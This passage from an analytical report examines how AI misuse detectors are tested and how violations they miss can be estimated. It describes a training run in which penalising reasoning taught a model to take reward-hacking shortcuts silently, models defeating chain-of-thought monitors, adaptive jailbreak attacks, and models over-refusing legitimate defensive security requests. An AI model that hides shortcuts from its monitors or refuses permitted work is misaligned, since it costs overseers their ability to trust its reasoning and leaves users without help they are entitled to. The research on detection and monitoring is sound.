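Reports to government agencies are a useful check on AI companies' figures, because victims can report a cyberattack whichever model the attackers used. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen significantly since September. Attackers were combining software meant for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or with access to AI models from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

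If misusers moved from guarded models to other models, an AI company could see its blocks fall while attacks rose, with nothing in its own records to explain the difference. Resold access is easier to trace than use of an open model because the requests still reach the company that runs the model, although they arrive under somebody else's name.

UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that free tools for automated security testing appeared in 2026. These tools could have increased attacks even if no AI company had blocked anyone, which would be a simpler explanation for the timing. The attackers mostly exploited simple weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, so many of them may never have needed the most capable models.

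The NCSC's annual report also found that Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* describes this as an alternative to developing their own models from scratch, so the finding doesn't show that they left a commercial model because of its safeguards. Better evidence would be a record of the same attackers using a model with safeguards shortly before they changed tools, as in Zhipu's case.

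### Marker words in scientific papers

People can make a detector less accurate without breaking any rule. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, certain words, most famously "delve", suddenly became much more common in scientific papers. Researchers began to use these marker words to estimate how many papers AI had helped to write. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) compared word frequencies with those expected from earlier years and estimated that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024.

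Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and several other words that ChatGPT favours became less frequent in the abstracts of papers on the preprint server arXiv soon after people drew attention to them in early 2024. Less conspicuous words that ChatGPT also favours, such as "significant", continued to become more common. It is more likely that writers removed the words that might give them away than that they stopped using AI, which should have made both kinds of word less common. Developers may also have released models that use "delve" and the other conspicuous words less.

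Suppose a marker word appears in 1% of abstracts written without AI and 11% of those written with it. If authors use AI for 20% of abstracts, the word will appear in 3% of all abstracts. An analyst can recover the 20% from this figure by subtracting the 1% expected without AI and dividing the remaining 2 percentage points by the 10-point difference between the two rates.

Now suppose the word becomes famous and its rate in AI-assisted abstracts falls from 11% to 3%, while the use of AI doubles to 40%. The word will appear in 1.8% of all abstracts. The same calculation then gives an estimate of 0.8 / 10, or 8%, for the use of AI, which is less than half the earlier estimate even though actual use has doubled.

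Estimating only a minimum, as Kobak and colleagues do, is more robust. In this example, the excess of 0.8 percentage points would still support the claim that authors used AI for at least 0.8% of abstracts, which is true but almost useless. Even a minimum can fail if people who don't use AI start avoiding "delve" so that nobody suspects them, because the 1% baseline would then be too high.

Ordinary words are probably better markers of AI-assisted writing than strange ones, since fewer people will think to remove them. Analysts need recent texts of known origin to measure how often current AI-assisted writing contains each word, because a rate from 2023 may not hold for authors who have since read about these words.

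### A penalty that reached a model's written reasoning

A detector can also change the behaviour of a model in training. Reinforcement learning grades a model's attempts at tasks and strengthens whatever scores well. Some attempts score well by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a program might alter the test that checks it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can often spot a shortcut there because the model discusses it.

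Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. An attempt could lose points because the model had discussed a shortcut, and the model could more easily escape the penalty by taking the same shortcut without mentioning it. Google later analysed the run to estimate the effect. The run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released, so the results don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

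According to the main results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words and phrases related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. Among the shortcuts that Google identified, the share that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

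These percentages measure different things. The 61% is a relative fall in how often the model used certain language, not a share of shortcuts. The 26% is a relative rise in signs of shortcuts in the model's work. The 11.2% and 36.4% are the shares of all identified shortcuts that were silent at the beginning and end of training. These shares alone don't show whether the total rose or fell, because the silent share can rise when openly discussed shortcuts disappear.

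If the signs in the solutions rise and fall in proportion to shortcuts, there were roughly 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed fell from about 89 to 80, or about 10%. Hacking-related language fell by much more, 61%, so the model may have continued to mention many shortcuts but in fewer or different words. Because the proportionality is an assumption, the direction of these changes matters more than the exact numbers.

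The meaning of a count can also change quickly. Each hacking-related term in the reasoning corresponded to about three times as many signs of a shortcut at the end of training as at the start (1.26 / 0.39 = 3.2). A developer still using the starting ratio at the end would have underestimated shortcuts by about two-thirds.

For comparison, Google did a second run in which the model's reasoning was no longer scored, and hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. Models can become less open about shortcuts even without a penalty on their reasoning. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded those answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 88% of responses followed such a hint without admitting it. A rise in silent shortcuts during a single run could therefore have a cause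 other than the penalty. Google's second run is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in hacking-related language, but less direct evidence that it caused the whole rise in silent shortcuts.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe earlier experiments which also found that penalising the cheating a monitor flags can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their method instead directs what the model learns from each flagged attempt into a separate set of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), which the developers delete after training. The method prevented even some cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, but they tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

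Google's usual policy is to keep monitors out of training. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it says that it doesn't train directly against its monitors or use their output as a training signal. The accident shows that such a policy depends on careful engineering. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites three such incidents at Anthropic and argues that the company's procedures were inadequate. "CoT" stands for "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning.

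### How training differs from deliberate evasion

The effect of Google's penalty resembles a user's choice between forms of a violation, and similar arithmetic applies. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point if the monitor misses it and nothing if the monitor flags it. If the monitor flags 90% of the shortcuts that the model discusses and 20% of the silent ones, the discussed shortcuts earn 0.1 points on average and the silent ones earn 0.8. Honest attempts earn 0.5 on average if half of them succeed. Training will tend to favour silent shortcuts because they score best. Both kinds of shortcut should become rarer if the monitor flags more than half of the silent ones, or if the model becomes good enough to succeed honestly more than 80% of the time.

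A model in training can behave like a person who disguises a request to get past a filter, without intending to hide anything. The person knows that the filter exists, but silent shortcuts can become more common in training simply because attempts with them happened to score better, even if nothing in the model represents the monitor. For the same reason, training can't strengthen a shortcut that never occurs in any attempt, whereas a person can think of a new approach before trying it.

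Training also provides far more information than a single user can get. A user learns about only one request from an instant block, and may lose their account after too many failures. A training run can use huge numbers of scored attempts with no risk of a ban. The company that sent Claude 12,000 test requests did something similar, and it also found weaknesses that a single user might never have found.

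However, developers can study a model in training much more easily than they can study misusers. The model's behaviour stays in the developer's own records, whereas misusers can switch to another company's model. Developers can also repeat a training run without the penalty, as Google's comparison did in effect, and examine the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. Anthropic can't rerun the summer of 2026 without Fable's safeguards to see what Zhipu would have done. In training, developers can also reserve a monitor for measurement and never use it for scoring.

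Keeping a monitor out of a model's training score doesn't remove all the pressure toward evading it. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, it may choose the version that hides its shortcuts best. This can happen without any version learning to evade the monitor, just as bans remove the users who are easiest to catch even if the remaining users don't change their behavior.

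More capable models may also evade monitors in ways closer to how people do. thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a reason to, though its performance on hard tasks suffers. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has even more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for that ability didn't exist yet.

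## Why detectors do better in tests than in use

Before a company relies on a detector, it usually measures the detector's recall, which is the share of violations in a calibration set that it catches. The figure may appear in an announcement, and readers use it to judge how much misuse gets through. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) cautions that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", where an eval is a test of how a model behaves.

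A test that overstates a detector's recall can make people greatly underestimate how many violations it misses. Suppose a detector has a published recall of 95% and correctly flags 950 violations in a month. A reader who trusts the published figure will conclude that the detector missed 50. If its recall on what people are doing now is only 50%, it missed 950.

### Test items from the same sources as the training data

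Developers often build detectors from public datasets of attacks and harmless requests. They mix the datasets together, train on most of the items and test on the rest. Although no item is used for both training and testing, items from the same dataset appear in both parts, and these tend to share a format and phrases. A detector can then score well by recognising which dataset an item came from. For example, if every item in a collection of office emails is harmless, any feature that identifies a text as one of those emails also predicts that it is harmless.

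In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates results, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious. The malicious items included requests for harmful information, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that an AI agent will read). The main detectors were probes built on four language models. A probe is a simple classifier that works from a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt.

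In the ordinary test, called cross-validation, Fomin divided the mixed items into five parts, trained a probe on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each part. In the stricter test, Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets except one and tested it on that one. The score in both tests was the chance that the probe ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

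With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 in the stricter one, which means it ranked 0.4% and 8.8% of pairs wrongly. Across the four models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Results varied widely between datasets, which these averages do not show. Accuracy on a dataset of attempts to make a model reveal a password fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when that dataset was left out of the probe's training. On another dataset, it fell by only 1.2 points. In the stricter test, recall was 91% on one collection of harmful requests and 43% on another. On one set of injections, recall was 98.9% for a probe on Llama and 0% for a probe on the smallest model, so a good result on one model did not mean a good result on another.

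Part of the gap may come from probes recognising datasets. A simple classifier using the same internal activity could tell which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that this explains the whole gap, though. Removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed one probe's score, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

The stricter score doesn't predict recall in use either. Leaving one dataset out is still too easy a test if the datasets' creators all worked in similar ways, and it may be too hard a test if the missing dataset is unlike anything real users write. But the score is a better guide than cross-validation, because future violations won't come from the datasets that the detector trained on.

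### Synthetic conversations about nuclear weapons

For some violations, a company has few real examples or can't share them. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that detects conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had spent a year testing Claude and then given Anthropic a list of warning signs. Because the agency had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect users' conversations, they tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

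The test contained a much larger share of harmful prompts than real traffic does. Anthropic also reported that 96.2% of all the labels were correct. The other 3.8% were all harmful prompts that the detector missed. Since it missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful (3.8 / 5.2). In real conversations with Claude, even harmless discussion of nuclear topics is rare.

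The small share of harmless prompts also weakens the evidence about false flags. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and finding no false flags among those 80 is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3.7%.

The classifier produced false positives when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations in which people were only discussing those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic described real traffic as "more complex and surprising" than the test prompts, but said the classifier still performed well.

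The evidence for that is much better for false flags than for recall. Anthropic's main example of success is that the classifier caught prompts from its own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Their prompts were deliberately concerning and probably looked more like the synthetic test than like the requests of someone trying to avoid attention. Anthropic gave no recall figure for real traffic. Reviewers see the false flags but not the missed violations, so a company can discover that its estimate of the false positive rate was too optimistic long before it learns the same about recall.

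Synthetic prompts also omit whatever their designers overlook. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used prompts based on the NNSA's list both to train the classifier and to test it. If the list omitted a route to a weapon, the training data and the test probably did too, and the omission would not have affected the 94.8%. Anthropic also refined the classifier over several rounds of testing. If it reused prompts in later rounds, the final score would have been higher than on a fresh set.

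### Recognising an attack by its form

A detector can also do well on known attacks by recognising how they look rather than what makes them harmful. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested for this by varying how harmful a request was separately from how heavily it was disguised. They classed 990 plain prompts as benign, borderline or harmful, and made more than 5,000 disguised versions of them. They then compared five specialised detectors with general language models that were simply asked whether each prompt was harmful.

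The table gives some of the results.

| System | Kind | Direct harmful requests caught | Disguised requests caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | General model | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | Specialised | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
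| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The paper's own summary table has the headings of the two recall columns the other way round, but its text and its breakdown by kind of harm fit the order given here.)

LLM Guard caught 80% of the disguised requests and almost none of the direct ones, which a human reviewer would find easier to spot. It was evidently reacting to the disguise, but both it and Prompt Guard missed attacks that made simple changes to how the text was written, while catching some more sophisticated ones. Their measured recall therefore depended heavily on which disguises the test included.

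This comparison is somewhat unfair to detectors designed only to spot manipulation. Fomin tested a detector from LLM Guard's developer, trained on prompt injections, and it caught none of the harmful requests either. A company could reasonably pair such a detector with another that checks the subject of a request. But quoting its recall on disguised requests as its recall on unsafe requests in general would be a mistake.

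Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse takes general ability, which task-specific training cannot replace. NeMo, the best of the specialised systems, fits this explanation because it was built on a general model, GPT-3.5. GPT-4's first place is less certain because GPT-4 also suggested the initial labels. However, two human experts reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts, and the researchers kept a separate set for evaluating GPT-4.

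Fomin's results show that the conclusion doesn't extend to every general model. Llama Guard, a specialised detector from Meta, caught 97.4% of Fomin's harmful requests. A small general model given the same requests caught 85.8%, and it caught only 7.1% of injections hidden in other material. When Fomin reworded the general model's instructions and tested it on a smaller sample, its recall on these injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. General models have become far more capable since these tests, so the case for using them as detectors is probably stronger now, but the instructions still need testing along with the model.

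The choice of test matters for Llama Guard too. Its recall of 97.4% came from two collections of harmful requests. In the benchmark by Mariaccia and colleagues, a later version averaged only about 63% across eleven kinds of direct harmful request, and caught less than half of those for disinformation and for unqualified expert advice. Neither study could test the detectors that Anthropic and other large AI companies use internally, so we can't tell from these figures how well those detectors work.

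Relying on the wording of a request also causes false positives. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to language models during a competition to defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They were 2.72 times as likely to refuse if a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even when students explained that they were defending a system. The models never refused requests for help reading logs, a defensive task that uses little of this vocabulary.

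These were refusals by models, not flags from a separate detector, but refusing and flagging both depend on telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A detector that relied on the same words would do very well in a test that compared requests for malware with ordinary business questions, but much worse on requests from people whose job is to study malware.

### Agreement with another detector

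A company can avoid synthetic prompts by testing on real traffic, but then it needs labels for that traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused.

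The idea relies on a finding by Mariaccia and colleagues that models sometimes answer prompts that they classify as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such prompts, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A model that has just given a harmful answer may still be able to classify the conversation as harmful.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* described the 78% correctly. But the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* reported it as the share of all harmful conversations that the system found (its recall), which nobody has measured.

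For example, suppose there are 1,000 violations and the stronger classifier flags 700 of them, with no false positives. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 546. It might also catch anywhere from none to all of the 300 that the stronger classifier missed, so the recall of self-assessment could be anywhere from 55% to 85%. The low end is more likely if both systems tend to miss the same violations, which is plausible because both are language models that follow written instructions.

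The test can also understate self-assessment's accuracy. If some of the stronger classifier's flags are wrong, the test counts self-assessment's correct decisions to ignore them as misses. And if that classifier also decided which conversations counted as harmless, some of self-assessment's apparent false positives may be violations that the classifier missed.

Anthropic's other methods appear to miss a good deal of misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified. According to Prothom Alo, self-assessment found more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse in August alone, all connected with one customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities. A test that used only the other methods' flags as labels would have given self-assessment no credit for these findings.

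Self-assessment also did well in a test related to Fomin's. It caught 90% of fraud and cyberattacks even after the researchers removed examples of both from its training data. This suggests it can detect kinds of harm it wasn't trained on, although nobody in that test was trying to evade it.

### When the attackers can respond

All the recall figures so far come from static tests, in which the items stay the same whatever the detector does. An adaptive test can give very different results for the same system. Attackers succeeded 79% of the time when there was no safeguard, 54% when self-assessment was the only safeguard, and 25% when Anthropic used a dedicated blocker.

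Self-assessment thus stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (25 of every 79), while the dedicated blocker stopped about two-thirds. If self-assessment had stopped 78% of them, attackers would have succeeded only about 17% of the time. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since one measures agreement about conversations in general and the other measures attacks stopped. But anyone who had used the 78% to estimate protection against attackers would have greatly overestimated it.

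Detectors do worse in adaptive tests than in static ones partly because an attacker can try again. If a detector catches 78% of attempts and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%. If it catches 94%, the chance is still 27%. In practice, these chances are lower when attempts are similar, because a detector that catches one will often catch the others, and higher when attackers learn from their failures.

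Attackers can also spread an attack over a conversation. In advice on safety tests quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic says a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Like many tests, the benchmark by Mariaccia and colleagues used only single messages, so it couldn't measure this.

Adaptive tests have often overturned published results. Fomin cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. Fomin warns that leaving whole datasets out of training doesn't test resistance to such attacks, because a detector may do well on an unfamiliar dataset and still fail against someone searching for its weaknesses.

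The 54% probably overstates how often people get past self-assessment as it is now used. According to Business Today, the system flags conversations for later review without blocking them, and users don't see the assessments. Attackers therefore learn little from the flags, but recall could fall if Anthropic began using the assessments to block requests.

### What a useful test reports

A recall figure should come with the dates of the test data and of the detector version tested. Anthropic acknowledged in its May 2025 report on safeguards that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically" as attackers and defenders adapt.

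The report should also state which sources were not in the detector's training data. "Held-out data" can mean unseen items from a dataset used in training or an entirely new dataset, and in Fomin's study this choice changed accuracy by as much as 25 points.

Readers need to know a detector's recall for each form of violation, because users may attempt them in different proportions from the test. In Fomin's study, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. At those rates, its overall recall would be 91% on a test with 90% harmful requests and 10% jailbreaks, but 36% if the proportions were reversed.

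Each of these figures means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. One detector in Fomin's comparison caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Raising the threshold on Fomin's own probe cut false positives from 6.8% to 3.7%, but it also lowered recall on jailbreaks from 71% to 60%.

The result of an adaptive test also depends on how hard the attackers tried. Finding no successful attacks is much stronger evidence of security after months of work by experts than after an afternoon. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) accounts for effort by reporting the number of serious weaknesses that human testers found per attempt, which was 2.2 times lower with a newer design than with an older one. The companies' industry body has also proposed rating how easy each bypass is to find, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks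 across capability gains*.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this for the largest models. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic recommends that developers report statistical uncertainty, compare AI graders with human experts and document their set-up so that others can repeat a test. A developer can follow this advice without revealing how the detector works, although outsiders would still need access to the system to repeat the test.

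### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Adaptive tests can make a detector look worse than it is for most traffic, because most users aren't determined attackers. Many violations come from people who make a request once, in plain words, and give up if it fails. The gap in Anthropic's biological filters provides some support for this. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, yet Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse. A company estimating its total violations shouldn't apply the recall from an adaptive test to all its users.

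The objection is much weaker when applied to the violations that the detector misses. Suppose that casual users make 950 violations, of which the detector catches 90%, and determined attackers make 50, of which it catches 20%. The detector misses 95 of the casual users' violations and 40 of the attackers'. The attackers make only 5% of all violations but about 30% of the missed ones. Overall recall is 86.5%, so the 90% from a static test would be nearly right as an average. But someone who applied that 90% to the attackers would expect 5 of their 50 violations to get through, when 40 do.

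How much this matters depends on the type of harm. For insults or spam, 95 missed cases from casual users may well be worse than 40 from determined ones, but for biological weapons, a single success by a capable person could do more harm than all the other cases in the count. Other people can also copy a successful attack, as users copied new spellings on Instagram.

An adaptive test can underestimate how well a detector will work, even against determined attackers, because testers usually don't risk losing an account and may know more about the detector than an outsider could. It can also overestimate the detector, because testers have a limited budget, while the AI company that sent Claude 12,000 test requests had a commercial reason to keep going. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by testing at several levels of effort and knowledge and comparing the results with what their investigators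 find real attackers doing.

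## Estimating the violations that a detector misses

Tests can't show how many violations a detector misses in this month's traffic, so a company has to examine that traffic, including what the detector passed. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of detectors for psychologically risky chatbot replies, checked 100 flagged cases to estimate how often flags were right. It acknowledges that it could not estimate recall or prevalence without a representative sample of all replies.

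The earlier example with two forms of violation can be used to test each method because we know the true total, 2,000 violations per million conversations. When 1,200 of these move from form A to form B, flags fall from 2,518 to 1,678 and recall falls from 76% to 34%, so the detector misses 1,320 violations. A method that works despite adaptation should still estimate a total of 2,000.

### Random samples of unflagged traffic

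The most direct method is to draw conversations at random from those the detector passed and have people read them. If reviewers find k violations in n conversations, and the detector left U conversations unflagged, the estimated number of missed violations is

U × k / n.

After the move, 998,322 conversations are unflagged and 0.13% of them are violations, so reviewers who check 5,000 of them find about 6.6 violations on average. If they find seven, the estimate is about 1,400 missed violations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 560 to 2,900.

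Even an estimate this rough can help to tell displacement from deterrence. If flags had fallen because people gave up, only 387 violations would remain unflagged, and reviewers would find about two of them in 5,000 reviews. The chance of finding five or more would be about 5%. But under displacement, reviewers would find four or fewer about a fifth of the time, so a low count doesn't rule displacement out. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the estimate would require finding about 100 violations, which would take about 76,000 reviews.

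If reviewers find no violations in n random unflagged conversations, the share of violations among all unflagged conversations could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper 95% confidence limit. When the share is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which is 5% when np is about 3. Finding none in a sample of 5,000 is therefore consistent with up to about 600 missed violations per million unflagged conversations.

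Such a limit can sound more reassuring than it is when few conversations carry the risk. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash, led by its developer, Slingshot AI. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing how the system had labelled them. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the upper limit on failures is 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations called for crisis resources, so Ash could fail in half of those and still be within the limit. A language model that screened conversations for the audit also flagged all six, which is compatible with a recall of anywhere from 54% to 100%.

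Even when very few of the items that a detector clears are violations, they can make up a substantial share of all violations. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, had a language model label nearly 125,000 conversations between programmers. A second program picked out 1,874 labels that looked doubtful, and people checked those. The researchers then read a random sample of 4,800 of the other conversations that the model had labelled non-toxic. Four (0.083%) were toxic, and the researchers concluded that their procedure missed very few toxic conversations. However, 0.083% of the roughly 122,000 conversations in that group is about 100, compared with 946 that the procedure labelled toxic. The procedure therefore probably missed around a tenth of the toxic conversations, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 22%.

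Random sampling still works well when people adapt to the detector, because it doesn't use the detector's recall. If someone switches to form B, the violation is as likely to enter the sample as any other unflagged conversation. The method requires that the company can sample all of its traffic and that reviewers recognise a violation when they read one.

### Weighted sampling at Pinterest

Reviewers of a random sample spend almost all their time on harmless items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest reduces this time. Pinterest's system has run daily for over a year and estimates prevalence as the share of views that go to violating content, the measure that Facebook also preferred.

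Each day the system draws a sample of posts. On any draw, a post's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + floor).

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to find violations for enforcement. It affects a post's chance of being sampled but not its label, so a high-scoring post that breaks no rule still counts as harmless. The floor is a small positive number that gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection. Without it, a type of violation that the models scored at zero could never enter the sample, and no later calculation could correct for its absence. New posts without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

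This sample contains far too many risky posts to represent the platform, so the system divides each sampled post's views by the probability of drawing that post. It then divides the sum of these adjusted views for violating posts by the sum for all sampled posts. If one post was ten times as likely to be sampled as another with the same number of views, it counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, using risk scores to choose posts put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as choosing by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next.

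An AI company could sample unflagged conversations in the same way, although each conversation would usually count once. Suppose a risk score puts 20,000 of the 998,322 unflagged conversations in a high-risk group, and reviewers read 2,500 conversations from that group and 2,500 from the rest. Each violating conversation they find in the high-risk group stands for 8 conversations, and each one they find in the rest stands for about 391. The table compares this method with a plain random sample of 5,000.

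| | Plain random sample | Weighted, 90% of missed violations in the high-risk group | Weighted, 50% in the high-risk group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected finds | 6.6 | 149 | 84 |
| Average estimate of missed violations | 1,320 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| Standard error | 513 | 244 | 513 |

All three estimates are right on average. When the score works well, weighting halves the standard error. Achieving the same reduction without weighting would take four times as many reviews. When half the missed violations have low scores, weighting does not improve precision, even though reviewers find nearly 13 times as many violations. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where reviewers find only one or two violations and each adds 391 to the estimate.

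Users who learn to avoid a detector will probably lower their risk scores as well if the scores come from similar models. Adaptation then makes weighted estimates less precise without biasing them. Dobi and colleagues found this in a simulation where the score became much worse at separating violations from harmless posts. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the confidence interval widened by 63%. Relying too heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, also made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

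The floor doesn't remove this problem. If a new form of violation scored close to zero, most daily samples would include none of it, so the estimate would usually be too low. On the rare days when a sample did include such a post, its large weight would make the estimate jump.

A language model labels most of Pinterest's sample, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Its errors can distort the estimate more than sampling error does. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the harmless views as violating, about half of the measured violations are false. Missing a tenth of the real violations would lower the estimate by only about a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives. It also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers to measure both kinds of error.

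Because false positives push the estimate up, Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect until it has relabelled the sample and experts have checked the violations that affect the estimate most. These checks can't reveal a new form of violation that the labelling model misses, which would make prevalence appear to fall. The subsample labelled by humans is the main protection against that.

The labels trigger no enforcement, so the measurement gives users no information that would help them adapt to it. But Pinterest keeps the absolute prevalence of sensitive violations confidential, so outsiders can't compare its estimates with their own.

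### Correcting the flag rate

A company that knows its detector's error rates can also work backwards from the flags. Written as shares of all conversations, the earlier formula for the number of flags becomes:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for prevalence gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

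In the two-form example, before the move, the flag rate is 0.2518% and the false positive rate is 0.1%. With a recall of 76%, the formula gives 0.1518 / 75.9, or 0.2%, which is the correct rate of 2,000 violations per million conversations.

After the move, the flag rate is 0.1678%. An analyst who still uses the old recall of 76% gets 0.0678 / 75.9, or about 893 violations. The new recall of 34% gives 0.0678 / 33.9, which is the true 2,000. The outdated correction is more misleading than the raw count, because flags fell by a third but the corrected estimate falls by 55%. The correction subtracts the false flags, which did not change, and leaves only the correct flags, which fell by a larger percentage than the total.

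Even with up-to-date error rates, a small error in the false positive rate can change the formula's estimate a lot when violations are rare. If the company believes the false positive rate is 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the estimate after the move drops from 2,000 to about 1,410. At 0.08% it rises to about 2,590, and above 0.1678% it turns negative. Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 harmless conversations with trusted labels.

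Errors in the recall estimate matter most when recall is low, because the formula then divides by a small number. If true recall is 76%, an error of five percentage points changes the estimate from 2,000 to about 1,880 or 2,140, depending on the direction of the error. If true recall is 10%, the same error changes it to about 1,330 or 4,040. A confidence interval that ignores uncertainty in recall will be much too narrow.

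Current recall is difficult to measure because violations are rare, which is also why the company needs the formula. A random sample of 5,000 conversations from all traffic would contain about 10 violations, far too few to estimate recall precisely. A calibration set contains more violations, but they are usually of known forms.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, avoided this problem when estimating how many Texas police reports on road crashes recorded that a pregnant person was involved. A keyword search selected 6,840 of about five million reports, and a language model classified 5,333 of these as real cases. Rafe and Das applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to this smaller group, where roughly 78% of the reports were real cases, so small errors in the false positive rate had little effect on the estimate. The formula would have failed on all five million reports, where only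 about one in a thousand is a real case.

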